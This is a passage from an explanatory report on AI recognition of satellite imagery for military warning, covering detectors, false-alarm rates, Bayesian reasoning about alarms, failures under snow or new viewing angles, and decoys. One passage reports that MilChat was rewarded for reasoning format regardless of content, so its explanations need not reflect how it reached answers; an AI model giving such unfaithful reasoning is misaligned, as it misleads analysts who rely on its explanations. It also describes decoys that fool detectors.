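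*Near-Real-Time Conflict-Related Fire Detection in Sudan Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (Atwal, Pfoser and Rothbart, 2025) uses a more robust method to find areas burned in the fighting. The researchers divided Planet satellite images into tiles about 100 metres across. A neural network reduced each tile to 128 numbers that summarise what the ground looks like, and the researchers measured how much those numbers differed before and after an attack. The method needed no labelled examples of fires in Sudan, and in good conditions it could find burned areas within 24 to 30 hours. However, a large difference shows only that the tile has changed, and can't by itself distinguish a fire from a harvest or a flood.

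Another approach is to detect the objects in each picture first, then compare the two lists. In the ship experiment by Castro Traba and colleagues, the software looked for the set of matches that fitted best overall, then dropped any in which the ships were more than a kilometre apart or differed in size by more than 20 per cent. A ship without a match had probably arrived or departed. Because the software compared only positions and sizes, it did not need perfectly aligned pictures, and it could match ships that had switched off their identity broadcasts.

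But it could not tell two similar ships apart. Most of its matches were plausible in size and place, but identity broadcasts confirmed a much smaller share, partly because some ships weren't broadcasting and partly because in crowded anchorages a similar ship had sometimes taken the first one's place. Counting aircraft at Norland's airfield has the same weakness. If 12 transports left overnight and 12 bombers arrived, the count would still be 12.

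Software needs frequent pictures to track a moving object. A drone's video shows a truck many times a second, so software can link its positions easily. A cargo ship travelling at 15 knots covers more than 600 kilometres between daily satellite passes, and the next picture of the same waters may show several similar ships. Analysts have to fill the gap with radio signals, radar or more satellites.

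### SMART: searching for a process

A single picture can show an aircraft, but building a missile base is a process that appears over several pictures, with bare earth in one and foundations or roofs in later ones. IARPA, which funds research for US intelligence, set up SMART (Space-Based Machine Automated Recognition Technique) to find such processes automatically. SMART's manager, Jack Cooper, said that searching huge areas "won't ever be perfect with algorithms" but that automating the search could free analysts for harder questions (IARPA, 2022).

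The programme's test case was heavy construction, such as factories, hospitals and blocks of flats. Goldberg and colleagues, who helped to build the tests, defined a site as an area of more than 8,000 square metres, slightly larger than a football pitch. Software had to find the sites and date them, label each picture of a site as site preparation, active construction or post-construction, and predict when unfinished work would end. It also had to ignore detached houses, golf courses, solar farms and demolition with no rebuilding. Many of these begin with cleared ground, as a factory does. McVicar, Avant and colleagues (2025) point out in *Smartflow* that telling them apart takes pictures from several dates. Their model, built at the satellite company BlackSky, analyses the shapes in each of ten pictures of a place, then how those shapes change over time.

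Labelling was slow and expensive. Annotators had to search more than seven and a half years of imagery, and by 2023 they had marked 1,174 construction sites in detail, along with 516 negative examples. IARPA had wanted the labels to distinguish finer stages of construction, but the available images were too sparse for annotators to do this reliably. When two groups of annotators labelled the same 50 sites, they agreed substantially but not completely, so the software was trained on uncertain labels. A second, cheaper dataset gave only start and end dates for more than 28,500 sites.

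*GeoWATCH for Detecting Heavy Construction in Heterogeneous Time Series of Satellite Images* (Crall, Greenwell and colleagues, 2024) describes how one SMART system worked. The system combined each satellite's pictures from a year into a single typical image, which helps to remove passing clouds. A network then gave every ten-metre pixel a score for construction. The software joined high-scoring pixels into shapes, discarded those too small or too large to be plausible sites, and fetched detailed imagery only for the remaining shapes. A second analysis, with two-metre pixels, labelled the stages of work. The system took the start date from the first picture labelled as site preparation.

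Kitware, the company behind this system, reported in *IARPA SMART Project Builds on Construction Detection Mission* (2024) that it exceeded its detection targets. But the design suits slow events. It could help an agency notice a new base or a field of missile silos, which take months or years to build. A field hospital that stood for two weeks would probably not appear in the year's typical image.

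The tests also gave the software all the pictures at once. It could use images from 2020 to decide whether work had begun in 2018, but a warning analyst has to judge from the pictures taken so far. Goldberg and colleagues acknowledged the difference. Their 2023 list of next steps for the programme included a way to process new pictures in small batches as they arrive and a new task on "transient activities", which are much shorter than construction.

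### Models that need fewer labels

Most warning indicators are rarer than building sites, and nobody has thousands of labelled pictures of, for example, Norland's field hospitals. Foundation models are one response to this shortage. Developers train a large network on a huge archive of mostly unlabelled images, for instance by hiding part of each picture and making the network fill it in. They then adapt it to a particular task with a much smaller set of labelled images. *Geospatial-Temporal Sensemaking of Remote Sensing Activity Detections with Multimodal Large Language Model* (Ramirez, Overman and colleagues, 2026) reviews several of these models, including SkySense, which uses sequences of both optical and radar images. Pierson writes that foundation models have already reduced the need for purpose-made labels, though she cites an essay and a Pentagon strategy document rather than a test.

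Some vision-language models convert pictures and text into lists of numbers, and are trained so that a picture and its description get similar lists. An analyst can then type "rows of tents beside a road" and search an archive for matches without training a detector to find tents. *Lens* (2026) describes a search tool that needs no further training and can search 1.3 million image patches in under half a second once it has indexed an area. It scores each patch relative to the average for that area, so a score of 0.45 means something different in a desert than in a city, and an agency could not set one alert threshold for the whole world.

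Other vision-language models answer questions about a picture in sentences. Ramirez and colleagues have turned SMART's labels into training material for one, with questions such as "What phase of construction is visible?" They paired pictures of the same site from different dates to produce about 2.3 million examples for comparison. But all of these examples come from 730 sites, so the model would still learn from a fairly small sample of the world. Ramirez and colleagues have not yet published results for the model.

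The MilChat project shows why a general model may need this kind of specialised training. Köksal and Alatan asked a large general-purpose model to describe their pictures of missile sites, and for 188 of them it mentioned nothing military. They then trained a model about one thirty-sixth the size on 301 pictures, and it recognised most of the sites in their test. The comparison favours the small model, because they chose mainly test pictures on which the large one had failed.

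MilChat also writes out its reasoning, pointing to features such as circular launch pads. One stage of training rewarded the model for using military terms when a picture showed a missile site and for avoiding them when it didn't. It also rewarded the model for formatting its reasoning correctly, whatever the reasoning said. A convincing explanation from such a model is therefore weak evidence of how it reached its answer, and an analyst still has to check the picture for the features it describes.

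### Processing on the satellite

Most satellites store their pictures until they pass over a ground station, then send them down a radio link for computers there to process. *SAT-Edge-Agent* (2026) lists the wait for contact, the limited link capacity and the processing on the ground as the main constraints. A satellite that runs the detector itself can send the result instead of the picture. The 24,000-pixel-wide picture of Norland's airfield, with four colour bands, is about 4.6 gigabytes before compression. The positions of 24 aircraft fit into roughly a kilobyte, which the satellite can send through a relay satellite without waiting for a ground station.

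Castro Traba and colleagues ran their ship software this way on a small satellite called CogniSAT-6. On its second pass over a port, the satellite needed to report only the ships that had no match from the first. They say that this cuts the delay from hours to minutes, and that a satellite could use the result to schedule another picture without instructions from the ground. Their test in orbit covered three pairs of pictures. On 25 March 2026, one of Planet's satellites photographed the airport at Alice Springs, Australia, and processed the picture on board to detect the aircraft. Planet (2026) reported 80 per cent accuracy for that first attempt and said it also aims to cut the delay from hours to minutes.

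Processing images in orbit does not shorten the wait for the satellite's next pass, and neither does faster analysis on the ground. *Towards Autonomous Aircraft Surveillance from Nanosatellites through On-Board Inference* (2026) explains that the onboard computers must also run on little power and withstand radiation, which limits the size of the models they can use.

A mistake in orbit can also be harder to correct. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) warns that software on a satellite may discard pictures, or act on them, before anyone on the ground has checked them. If the detector misses the aircraft and the satellite deletes the picture as empty, no analyst can find them later. *AI-Based On-Board Maritime Object Detection for Earth Observation Payload Data Reduction* (2026) therefore argues that engineers should judge such a system by how its errors affect the data that reaches the ground,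 as well as by its detection scores. One compromise is to send a small crop with each detection and keep the full image on board until a ground station can collect it. For Norland's 24 aircraft, the crops would total about three megabytes and show enough detail for the analyst to spot the fuel truck.

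## How well do these systems find rare things, and how many of their alarms are false?

Broad area search means looking for a rare object across a very large region. Software can do it quickly, but it examines so many pictures that even a low error rate produces many false alarms. Cannaday, Davis and colleagues (2020) calculate in *Broad Area Search and Detection of Surface-to-Air Missile Sites* that a detector with 99 per cent accuracy on small tiles would still make about 88,000 errors in 10,000 square kilometres, an area smaller than Jamaica. Their work builds on an experiment that University of Missouri researchers published in 2017, an early controlled test of whether people can search faster with a list of the software's detections.

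### Sixteen missile sites in south-east China

The targets were surface-to-air (anti-aircraft) missile sites. A typical site is 200 to 250 metres across, with four to six launch pads in a ring. The researchers divided about 94,000 square kilometres of land along the Chinese coast near Taiwan into ten cells. A public list included 14 sites in this area, with none in three of the cells. Participants found two more, bringing the total to 16.

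Three students first searched the images by eye. Each had spent 500 to 900 hours working with satellite imagery but had never looked for missile sites, so the researchers gave them an hour's briefing and about 15 sample pictures. The search took them 60 hours on average. The slowest, who took 77 hours, was the most accurate.

The researchers then trained a detector on 94 missile sites elsewhere in China. For negative examples, they used pictures of the ground five kilometres north, south, east and west of each site, so that the detector could not succeed just by recognising the local countryside. They flipped, rotated and shifted the 94 pictures to make nearly 900,000 training examples. With the threshold at 0.99, the detector found 94.5 per cent of the sites in test pictures and wrongly flagged 1.6 per cent of the pictures without a site.

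The real search covered about 88,640 square kilometres, which the software cut into 19.7 million overlapping squares. It produced about 9,300 detections in all, whereas a false positive rate of 1.6 per cent would have produced more than 300,000 false ones. The number was presumably lower because most of the ground looked less like a missile site than the negative examples did. The table in Cannaday and colleagues' paper gives 93,000 detections, but this is probably a misprint, since the 2017 figures for the ten cells add up to 9,278.

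The software merged neighbouring detections, discarded isolated ones and ranked the remaining 2,079 places. Together they covered about 136 square kilometres, or 0.15 per cent of the area searched. Only 15 of them contained a missile site, so the precision of the list was 0.7 per cent. The detector had also found the sixteenth site, with a score of 0.99999, but in only one square, so the software discarded it as an isolated detection.

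Four novices with no experience of satellite imagery then went through the list, pressing one key to accept a place and another to reject it. Two experienced reviewers did the same. The table compares all three groups. F1 combines precision and recall into one score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if both are high.

| | Three students, by eye | Four novices, with the list | Two experienced reviewers, with the list |
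|---|---|---|---|
| Average time | 60 hours | 42 minutes | 43 minutes |
| Sites each person found, out of 16 | 12, 14, 15 | 11, 14, 15, 15 | 15, 15 |
| Average recall | 85% | 86% | 94% |
| Average precision | 95% | 95% | 100% |
| F1 | 90% | 90% | 97% |

The novices matched the students' accuracy and covered the same area about 81 times as fast. They spent little more than a second on each place, and none of them accepted more than one false site. The detector reduced the area people had to look at, but their review raised precision from 0.7 per cent to 95 per cent. Had the software's list gone straight to a commander, more than 99 in 100 of the missile sites on it would have been false.

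### What the 42 minutes leave out

Even the fastest of the three students took 41 hours, so differences between the groups are very unlikely to explain most of the saving. The exact size of the saving is less certain, because nobody searched both ways and one person can shift the average of such small groups a lot. One of the two experienced reviewers was an author of the study and had prepared the briefing on how to recognise a missile site.

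The 42 minutes also exclude computing time. Training the detector took about 23 hours and running it took 13, on top of about eight hours to prepare the images for each full-sized cell. Computers can do this without an analyst, so it hardly affects the saving in labour, but it does delay a warning. Five people searching by eye could have covered the area in about 12 hours, before the software finished its list. Computers are much faster now, so the delay would be shorter today.

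Missile sites are easier to find than most indicators, because they are large, stay in one place for years and often have a recognisable layout. The detector was also trained on sites in the same country. Chinese sites resemble one another more than sites around the world do. In tests, the detector trained on fewer than 100 of them scored higher than one trained on about 2,200 sites worldwide. An agency watching for Norland's field hospitals would probably have none of these advantages.

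The recall figures cover only the sixteen sites that somebody found. If the public list, the detector and all nine people missed another site, it isn't counted as a miss, and true recall is lower than reported.

### Why fracking wells are easier

Precision depends on both how good the detector is and how common the target is. *Globally-scalable Automated Target Recognition (GATR)* (2020) describes a detector that reached 90 per cent recall and 85 per cent precision on fracking wells in North Dakota. The detector also searched 119,000 square kilometres of Pennsylvania in two hours and flagged 3,200 sites as wells. If its precision was the same there, about 480 of those alarms were false, or about one for every 250 square kilometres.

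At that rate, a detector searching the Missouri researchers' part of China would raise about 360 false alarms. Since the area has only 16 missile sites, the detector's precision would be about 4 per cent. This is lower than in Pennsylvania, despite the same rate of false alarms per square kilometre, because wells there are about 150 times as common as missile sites in south-east China.

The same software searched Crimea for aircraft, and some of those it found were crop dusters. These detections were correct, but they would have been false alarms for an analyst watching for preparations for an air attack.

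### Looking for the parts of a missile site

Cannaday and colleagues used a newer neural network to cut the list for the same area of China from about 2,100 places to 354, with all 16 real sites still included. They then searched a more detailed picture of each place with further detectors for launch pads, missiles and the vehicles that carry and fire them. In the most successful versions, a small neural network kept or removed each place based on the number of these components near its centre.

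| Method | Places on the list | Real sites among them | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 detector | 2,079 | 15 | 0.7% |
| 2020 detector, without components | 354 | 16 | 4.5% |
| 2020 detector with components, best version that kept every site | 55 | 16 | 29% |
| 2020 detector with components, version with the highest F1 | 26 | 15 | 58% |

This is a large improvement, though the last two rows probably overstate performance a little. The researchers tried more than 200 combinations of components and methods, and these rows show the ones that did best on the same 16 sites. A fairer test would apply the best combination to a region that wasn't used to choose it.

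The component detectors also helped less than their test results suggested. In testing, the detector for empty launch pads wrongly flagged only 0.3 per cent of the pictures that had none. At that rate, it would have kept about one of the 338 false places on the list. But 39 remained even when the researchers combined all the component detectors.

This is probably partly because each place contains many small tiles, which gives a detector many chances to make a mistake. The false places were also unusual, because one detector had already wrongly flagged them. A place that looks like a missile site from a distance is more likely than a random field to contain something resembling a launch pad.

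### SMART's scores

SMART, the US research programme that looks for large construction projects from space, set a harder task, because the software had to recognise the process of construction as well as find the site. *WATCH* (Greenwell, Crall and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of a Kitware system on 17 regions, using only free satellite images with pixels 10 to 30 metres wide. The average F1 was 43 per cent. The best region scored 71 per cent and the worst zero, and the five regions in the United States ranged from 8 to 59 per cent. The average is therefore a poor guide to how the system would do in a new place.

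The same system looks nearly perfect by another common measure, AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the probability that the system gives a random pixel from a construction site a higher score than a random pixel from elsewhere. The average was 98 per cent, and it was almost as high in the region where F1 was zero. AUC can be high even when most alarms are false, because the pixels elsewhere vastly outnumber those on construction sites. If even 2 per cent of the pixels elsewhere score as high as real construction, they can outnumber the real construction pixels. A supplier who quotes only AUC has therefore revealed very little about false alarms.

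Other results from the programme are less specific. Crall and colleagues show that F1 rose over 18 months, including in regions that the programme's testers had withheld from the developers. McVicar and colleagues published examples of sites their model found, but no scores. Goldberg and colleagues wrote in 2023 that preliminary results showed it was still difficult to identify the stage of construction and predict when it would end. Those two tasks may matter more for warning than finding the site, since a government would want to know when a new missile base will be ready for use.

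IARPA, which funds SMART, describes the programme's innovations as "erasing strategic surprise". An average F1 of 43 per cent falls far short of that, although the score comes from free images and SMART's detectors improved during the programme. Ramirez and colleagues cite a separate evaluation that several of the programme's testers published in 2025.

Detectors have improved since these studies, so a current one should leave fewer false candidates, but it is hard to say how many fewer. None of the recent tests of MilChat, Planet's aircraft detector in orbit and the ship-matching software involved searching a large region for a rare target and counting everything the software flagged, as the Missouri researchers did.

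### What an alarm means when attacks are rare

An analyst can usually tell whether a place is a missile site by looking at the picture. An alarm that Norland is about to attack is different, because no picture can confirm it and attacks are much rarer than missile sites. Bayes' rule shows how far such an alarm should change somebody's mind. In the formula, P(attack | alarm) means the probability of an attack given that the alarm has sounded:

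P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) / [P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) + P(alarm | no attack) × P(no attack)]

Suppose that the chance of an attack in any given week is 1 in 1,000, which is about 5 per cent a year. The system sounds the alarm in 95 per cent of the weeks when an attack is coming and in 2 per cent of the harmless ones. These figures are invented, and probably generous to the system. The probability of an attack after an alarm is then

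0.95 × 0.001 / (0.95 × 0.001 + 0.02 × 0.999) = 0.045, or about 4.5 per cent.

This result is easier to see with whole numbers. In 100,000 such weeks there would be 100 attacks, and the system would give an alarm for 95 of them. It would also give 1,998 false alarms, which is 2 per cent of the other 99,900 weeks. Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms, or about one in 22, would be real.

Better recall would hardly help. Even if the system never missed an attack, an alarm would have a 4.8 per cent chance of being real. Cutting the false positive rate from 2 per cent to 0.1 per cent would instead raise that chance to about 49 per cent. When an event is rare, how far an alarm can be trusted depends mostly on the false positive rate.

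The chance of an attack after an alarm also depends on the base rate, which the system can't supply. If analysts in a crisis already put the chance of an attack that week at 1 in 20, the same alarm would raise it to 71 per cent. If they put it at 1 in 10,000, the alarm would raise it to about half of one per cent. Two analysts can therefore agree about how good the software is and still disagree about what to do when it sounds an alarm.

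A week without an alarm lowers the chance of an attack from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 20,000, if the recall really is 95 per cent. If it were 50 per cent, a quiet week would only about halve the chance.

### Does a second alarm settle it?

A second system can make warnings much more reliable if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. The calculation is simpler with odds, which are 1 to 999 for an attack before any alarm. An alarm is 47.5 times as likely in a week with an attack coming as in a harmless week (0.95 / 0.02 = 47.5, the likelihood ratio). Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives about 1 to 21, the same 4.5 per cent as before. If a second, equally accurate system also raises an alarm, multiplying by 47.5 again gives odds of about 2.3 to 1 in favour of an attack, or 69 per cent.

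Real sources are seldom so independent. Suppose Norland holds an unannounced exercise in February. One system counts trucks in optical images and sounds the alarm, and another detects the same trucks by radar and does the same. Both identify the trucks correctly, but both alarms are false because the trucks are there for the exercise. The second alarm is good evidence that the trucks exist, but it adds almost no evidence that Norland intends to attack.

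The second alarm adds less if the second system is often wrong when the first one is. The table assumes the second system detects 95 per cent of the attacks that the first one detects.

| Chance that the second system is also wrong when the first is | Likelihood ratio of the second alarm | Chance of an attack after both alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent) | 47.5 | 69% |
| 10% | 9.5 | 31% |
| 50% | 1.9 | 8% |
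| 90% | 1.06 | 5% |

If the second system shares even one in ten of the first one's false alarms, the probability after both alarms drops from 69 to 31 per cent. An analyst who treated the two systems as independent would be far too confident, still putting it at 69 per cent.

A second source is more useful when fewer harmless events could trigger both alarms. If a military exercise triggered the first alarm, another satellite's image of the same vehicle park could trigger a second. A report that Norland's civilian hospitals are emptying their wards would be more informative, since armies rarely ask for that in an exercise. Using two different detectors on the same picture protects against some software errors, but if their developers trained them on the same labelled images, both may misidentify the same look-alikes.

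### A thousand airfields

An agency that watches many places will see rare coincidences every day. Norland's airfield, which held 12 aircraft on average, had about a 0.0015 chance of holding 24 or more on an ordinary day. If the agency watched 1,000 such airfields daily, it would get about 1.5 alerts a day by chance, or more than 500 a year. If the aircraft always travelled in groups of four, it would get about 80 alerts a day.

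One and a half alerts a day is manageable if an analyst can dismiss each in a few minutes, but it is far too many to send to a president as warnings. The agency could cut the alerts that arise by chance to about one a week by raising the limit from 24 aircraft to 27. But if Norland reinforced one of the airfields until it held 24 aircraft on average, the old limit would have about a 53 per cent chance of catching this on any given day, and the new one only about 30 per cent.

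If the system raised an alarm only when several neighbouring airfields had unusual counts on the same day, it would avoid most of the coincidences and still catch a large build-up. It would not avoid false alarms caused by storms or exercises, because these affect neighbouring airfields together.

### Where to set the threshold

Whether the stricter limit is better depends on the loss each kind of error causes. Let F be the loss from acting on a false alarm, and L the loss that acting in time would prevent. If the probability of an attack is p, acting is worthwhile on average when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when p is greater than F / (F + L).

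By this rule, even an alarm that is probably false can justify a response. If an alarm has a 4.5 per cent chance of being real, acting on it is worthwhile when that would prevent a loss more than 21 times as great as the harm done by acting on a false alarm. Asking an analyst to look at a picture easily meets that test, and sending a satellite for another look usually does too. Calling up reservists for a false alarm does much more harm, because it takes people away from their jobs and may alarm Norland. A sensible agency would therefore set a low threshold for asking an analyst and a much higher one for calling up reservists.

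The two shortest lists in Cannaday and colleagues' study contain 55 and 26 places. The shorter one leaves out 28 false sites and one real missile site. Checking those 29 places would take about 35 seconds at the novices' pace. Yet the shorter list has a much higher F1 score, at 71 per cent against 45, because F1 gives a miss and a false alarm the same weight. The researchers note that people searching for very rare objects often prefer to accept more errors in return for higher recall.

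Developers often choose thresholds by trying a range of settings and keeping the one with the best score, as Crall and colleagues did for one of the thresholds in their construction detector. This is reasonable for a research competition, but it builds in whatever balance of errors gives the best score. Nobody can put an exact figure on the harm of being unprepared for an invasion, and officials' estimates may differ by a factor of a hundred. But if officials don't make that judgement, the engineer makes it for them by picking the threshold.

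### When people stop answering the alarm

The calculation so far assumes that people respond to every alarm the same way, however many false ones they have seen. With the system described earlier, officials watching Norland would get about one false alarm a year and a real one about every 20 years. Many officials would change jobs without ever seeing a real one. If the agency watched ten such countries, it would get about ten false alarms a year.

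People who have seen only false alarms have good reason to expect the next one to be false too, but it is a mistake to treat a small chance of attack as zero. If the risk of attack after an alarm is 4.5 per cent, it is still 45 times as high as usual.

Ignored alarms lower the combined recall of the software and its analysts. If analysts open only half of the alerts, chosen more or less at random, a system with 95 per cent recall will alert them to fewer than 48 per cent of attacks. A system with 80 per cent recall that sent fewer alerts would do better if analysts opened them all. This is a reason to set the alert threshold somewhat higher than simply weighing missed attacks against false alarms would suggest.

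Cannaday and colleagues argue for reducing errors because large numbers of them can quickly cause "error fatigue" and give users a poor opinion of the software, but they did not measure this effect. A similar problem may have affected the 2017 experiment. Its researchers remarked that people who review candidates in quick succession tend to keep pressing the same key, which can lead even experts to make mistakes, so they included a way to go back. One novice rejected four real missile sites that were on the list, though the experiment can't show whether repetition was the cause. It also lasted less than an hour, whereas an analyst on a watch desk might face such a list every day for years.

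Agencies can reduce the strain without raising the threshold. If one exercise empties 30 vehicle parks, the software can group the detections into a single alert. It can also put the most suspicious places at the top of the list, so that a tired reviewer sees them first. In Cannaday and colleagues' study, combining the components raised the average rank of the real missile sites from 63rd to 16th on the list of 354. A perfect ranking would have averaged 8.5.

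Some alarms that look false may have been correct. If Norland calls off an attack because its neighbour mobilised after an alarm, the neighbour's officials will see only that no attack came. They may then trust the system less, even though it prevented a war.

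## When do recognition models fail, by accident or by an adversary's design?

A detector's test scores apply only to pictures like the ones in the test. Distribution shift is a difference between the pictures a model was trained on and the ones it processes in use. Snow can cause it by accident, and an adversary can cause it on purpose. Either way, the software keeps running and attaching confidence scores to its output, so users may not notice that it has stopped working.

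### Snow, jungle and a new camera angle

A network in training picks up any pattern that helps it match the labels, including patterns that have little to do with the object. Suppose an agency trains a tank detector on summer pictures of Norland. In those pictures a tank is a dark rectangle on paler ground, often with churned earth behind it. In February the ground is white, snow lies on the hulls and the low sun casts long shadows. An analyst can usually still make out the tanks, but the network may miss them because its training never required it to distinguish a tank from the summer field around it.

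Recognition models can also fail when the sensor, the viewing angle or the equipment being photographed changes. A new satellite may record slightly different colours or coarser pixels. A camera looking from the side captures a truck's wheels and height, while one looking straight down captures only its roof. In Ukraine, crews have welded metal cages over their tanks to protect them from drones, which changes the tanks' outline from above.

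Maven's developers ran into most of these problems. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book about the programme in 2026, told The Wire China that much of the early training video came from drones over the Middle East. In the Philippines, where the objects were different and the background was mostly green, accuracy fell to 30 per cent or lower. In Ukraine the software failed to recognise objects in snow and tanks that had lost their turrets, so it couldn't be used to judge the damage after a strike. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of her book, puts the earlier success rate in Afghanistan at 70 per cent.

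The best-known figures come from a February 2024 Bloomberg article, excerpted in OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024). According to the Kyiv Independent's account of Bloomberg's figures, soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent, falling to 30 per cent in snow. Another summary, *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, describes the human participants as analysts working with the XVIII Airborne Corps and notes that Maven's training data emphasised deserts.

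Accounts of the first trials differ. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* relayed an accuracy of about 80 per cent a week after combat trials began. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, writes that special forces in Somalia at first found the software useless and disconnected it, and that more than half of its early detections were wrong. Both figures could be correct. If software finds 80 of 100 real vehicles and wrongly marks 100 other things as vehicles, it has found 80 per cent of the vehicles (its recall), but 44 per cent of its detections are right (its precision).

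All these numbers need some caution. Most come from one reporter's sources, since Manson wrote both the Bloomberg article and the book that The Economist and Kraus reviewed. None of the accounts defines a success. The soldiers' score in snow is also missing, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from the software and how much from snow making tanks harder for anyone to see.

### Right one time in four, at 90 per cent confidence

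A fall in accuracy does more harm when the model's confidence scores stay high, as they did in an Air Force test. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described the test to Defense One in 2021, in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. An experimental model had done well with data from a sensor that viewed one surface-to-surface missile at a slant. The testers then gave it data from another sensor, which was used to look for several missiles from almost directly above. The model was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", Simpson said, but its confidence was 90 per cent.

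The way many classifiers compute their scores makes this kind of error easy. The network gives each label it knows a raw number, and a formula called softmax turns these numbers into shares that add up to 1. Suppose an unfamiliar object gets 5 for "missile launcher", 2 for "fuel truck" and 1 for "crane". The share for "missile launcher" is

e⁵ / (e⁵ + e² + e¹) = 0.94.

The formula only compares the labels with one another. It doesn't measure how closely the picture resembles the training data, and "none of these" isn't an option unless the developers add it. Raising the threshold, the usual remedy for false alarms, does little good if wrong detections score as high as right ones.

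Simpson didn't say how many pictures the testers used. They changed both the angle and the number of missiles, so the result can't show which change caused the failure. Air Force Times later described the 25 per cent as accuracy "in real conditions", a stronger claim than Simpson made. The test is good evidence that such a failure can happen, but it can't show how often it happens in systems now in service.

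The direct remedy is to train the model on pictures from the new angle. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot whom Defense One cited, pointed out that armed forces often have plenty of one kind of data, such as drone video, and very little of any other. Developers can fill some gaps with synthetic images, which software generates from real ones, but only for variations they have thought of. Testing can also show whether the model's confidence scores match how often it is right, and developers can build a system to give no answer when a picture is unlike its training data.

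### What is known about Maven since

Retraining helped in Ukraine. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team collected satellite images of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv and had its suppliers retrain their algorithms. Detection scores, which had fallen to between 10 and 30 per cent, started to recover, though she didn't say how far. *Point, click, destroy* reports that training one algorithm might take 10,000 accurately labelled images.

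In Ukraine, satellites could photograph the tanks on the road only after the invasion had begun, which was too late to help with warning. An agency could collect winter pictures of Norland's army in advance, but not pictures of equipment that Norland has so far kept indoors.

The other approach is to keep many specialised models. Whitworth, NGA's director at the time, said in GovCIO Media's *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis* that the agency had greatly increased their number because it can tailor each one to a situation. Someone still has to notice that the situation has changed and pick the right model, and a suitable one may not exist yet if the conditions are new, as with the first snow of a war.

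NGA says that Maven's models have since improved "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance", and CSIS writes that by all accounts the performance of the Maven Smart System has improved dramatically since 2024. Neither gives an accuracy figure. Whitworth told The Cipher Brief that the best measure of a year's progress was how quickly the agency ran its models, and that the delay had improved by 80 per cent, but faster models aren't necessarily more accurate.

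Manson reports that the US military began a large effort in 2023 to collect images of Chinese vessels. It recently showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that could recognise a Chinese destroyer, but she has learned that accuracy is still "not where anyone would want it to be". A drop of sea spray on a boat's only camera can interrupt the tracking. *Point, click, destroy* reports that long after Maven reached Ukraine, it still made ten incorrect detections per square kilometre. At that rate, there would be nearly 900,000 false detections in the area that the Missouri researchers' software searched for missile sites, and reviewing them at the novices' pace would take about 300 hours.

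The 2024 figures are therefore too old to describe the software now in use, and the government has published nothing to replace them. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven made targeting more accurate or reduced harm. Shabibi describes a strike near the Syrian village of Barisha in 2019, during the raid on the leader of Islamic State. Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander ordered the strike. It killed two men and maimed a third, who told NPR that they were labourers driving home from work. The US military rejected his claim. If his account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but people misjudged what it was doing.

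### A model's best and its consistent performance

Agencies also want general-purpose vision-language models. The one tested in MilChat often described missile sites without mentioning anything military. A lack of specialised knowledge could explain this, but two benchmarks from November 2026 show weaknesses in more basic perception. *HumanSightBench* (2026) contains 2,876 short questions about pictures. People find the questions easy, but current models still show consistent weaknesses.

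In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how reliably models answer easy questions. They wrote 136 groups of four questions. The questions in each group differ only in details such as names, order or layout, and more than half of the groups use pictures. Each of 18 models answered every question six times, and the researchers calculated the chance that four of those six answers, drawn at random, would all be correct. A model that was right five times out of six gets C(5,4) / C(6,4), or 5 / 15, so one wrong answer lowers its score for that question from 1 to a third. Multiplying the scores of the four questions in a group gives the chance of 16 correct answers in a row.

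The table shows five of the models. "Vision" covers tasks such as counting objects or reading signs.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right at least once in 16 tries | Right in all 16 tries | Right in all 16, vision only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 100% | 92.4% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 100% | 85.8% | 77.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 100% | 80.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 100% | 73.7% | 62.4% |
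| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 98.8% | 18.6% | 4.1% |

The first four models would look identical in a demonstration that showed each model's best attempt, but an agency that asked them about thousands of pictures a day would see large differences. About 73 per cent of wrong answers were errors of visual perception, mostly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. Partly hidden or overlapping objects contributed to 16 per cent of the failures the researchers classified, which suggests that models could struggle to count aircraft parked wingtip to wingtip.

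More computing time doesn't solve this. When the researchers cut Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its consistency score fell by 42 points on mathematical tasks but only 3 on vision tasks, so the extra reasoning had helped little with vision. Asking again also barely helps the best model. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8 per cent of the time with one try and 97.9 per cent with the best of four, because it kept failing the same questions. Checking the answer with another company's model may not help either, since different models tended to fail the same questions. On one spatial question, 15 of the 18 models answered incorrectly.

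These scores don't translate directly into error rates for satellite images. The pictures are mostly of everyday scenes, the models had no tools such as software for enlarging part of an image, and the researchers kept only questions that earlier models had sometimes failed. A detector trained for one job may also be far more consistent at it than a small general model. But the results are a good reason to ask a supplier for repeated trials on slightly altered pictures as well as an average score.

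### Decoys and camouflage

Armies have long used decoys successfully. Serbian forces set out dummy tanks and guns in Kosovo in 1999, and NATO aircraft bombed some of them. In 2022 The Washington Post reported that Ukraine's wooden copies of rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles.

Decoys can fool software too. In a 2020 exercise that OODA Loop describes, a program scanned satellite images for the XVIII Airborne Corps and selected a decommissioned tank as a target, and the soldiers who checked the selection agreed with it. The tank was the right target in the exercise, but an enemy could leave scrapped tanks in the open to trigger the same detection.

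Decoys can also hide a departure. If Norland replaced the 12 aircraft at its airfield with 12 good dummies, the count would stay at 12 and the system would send no alert.

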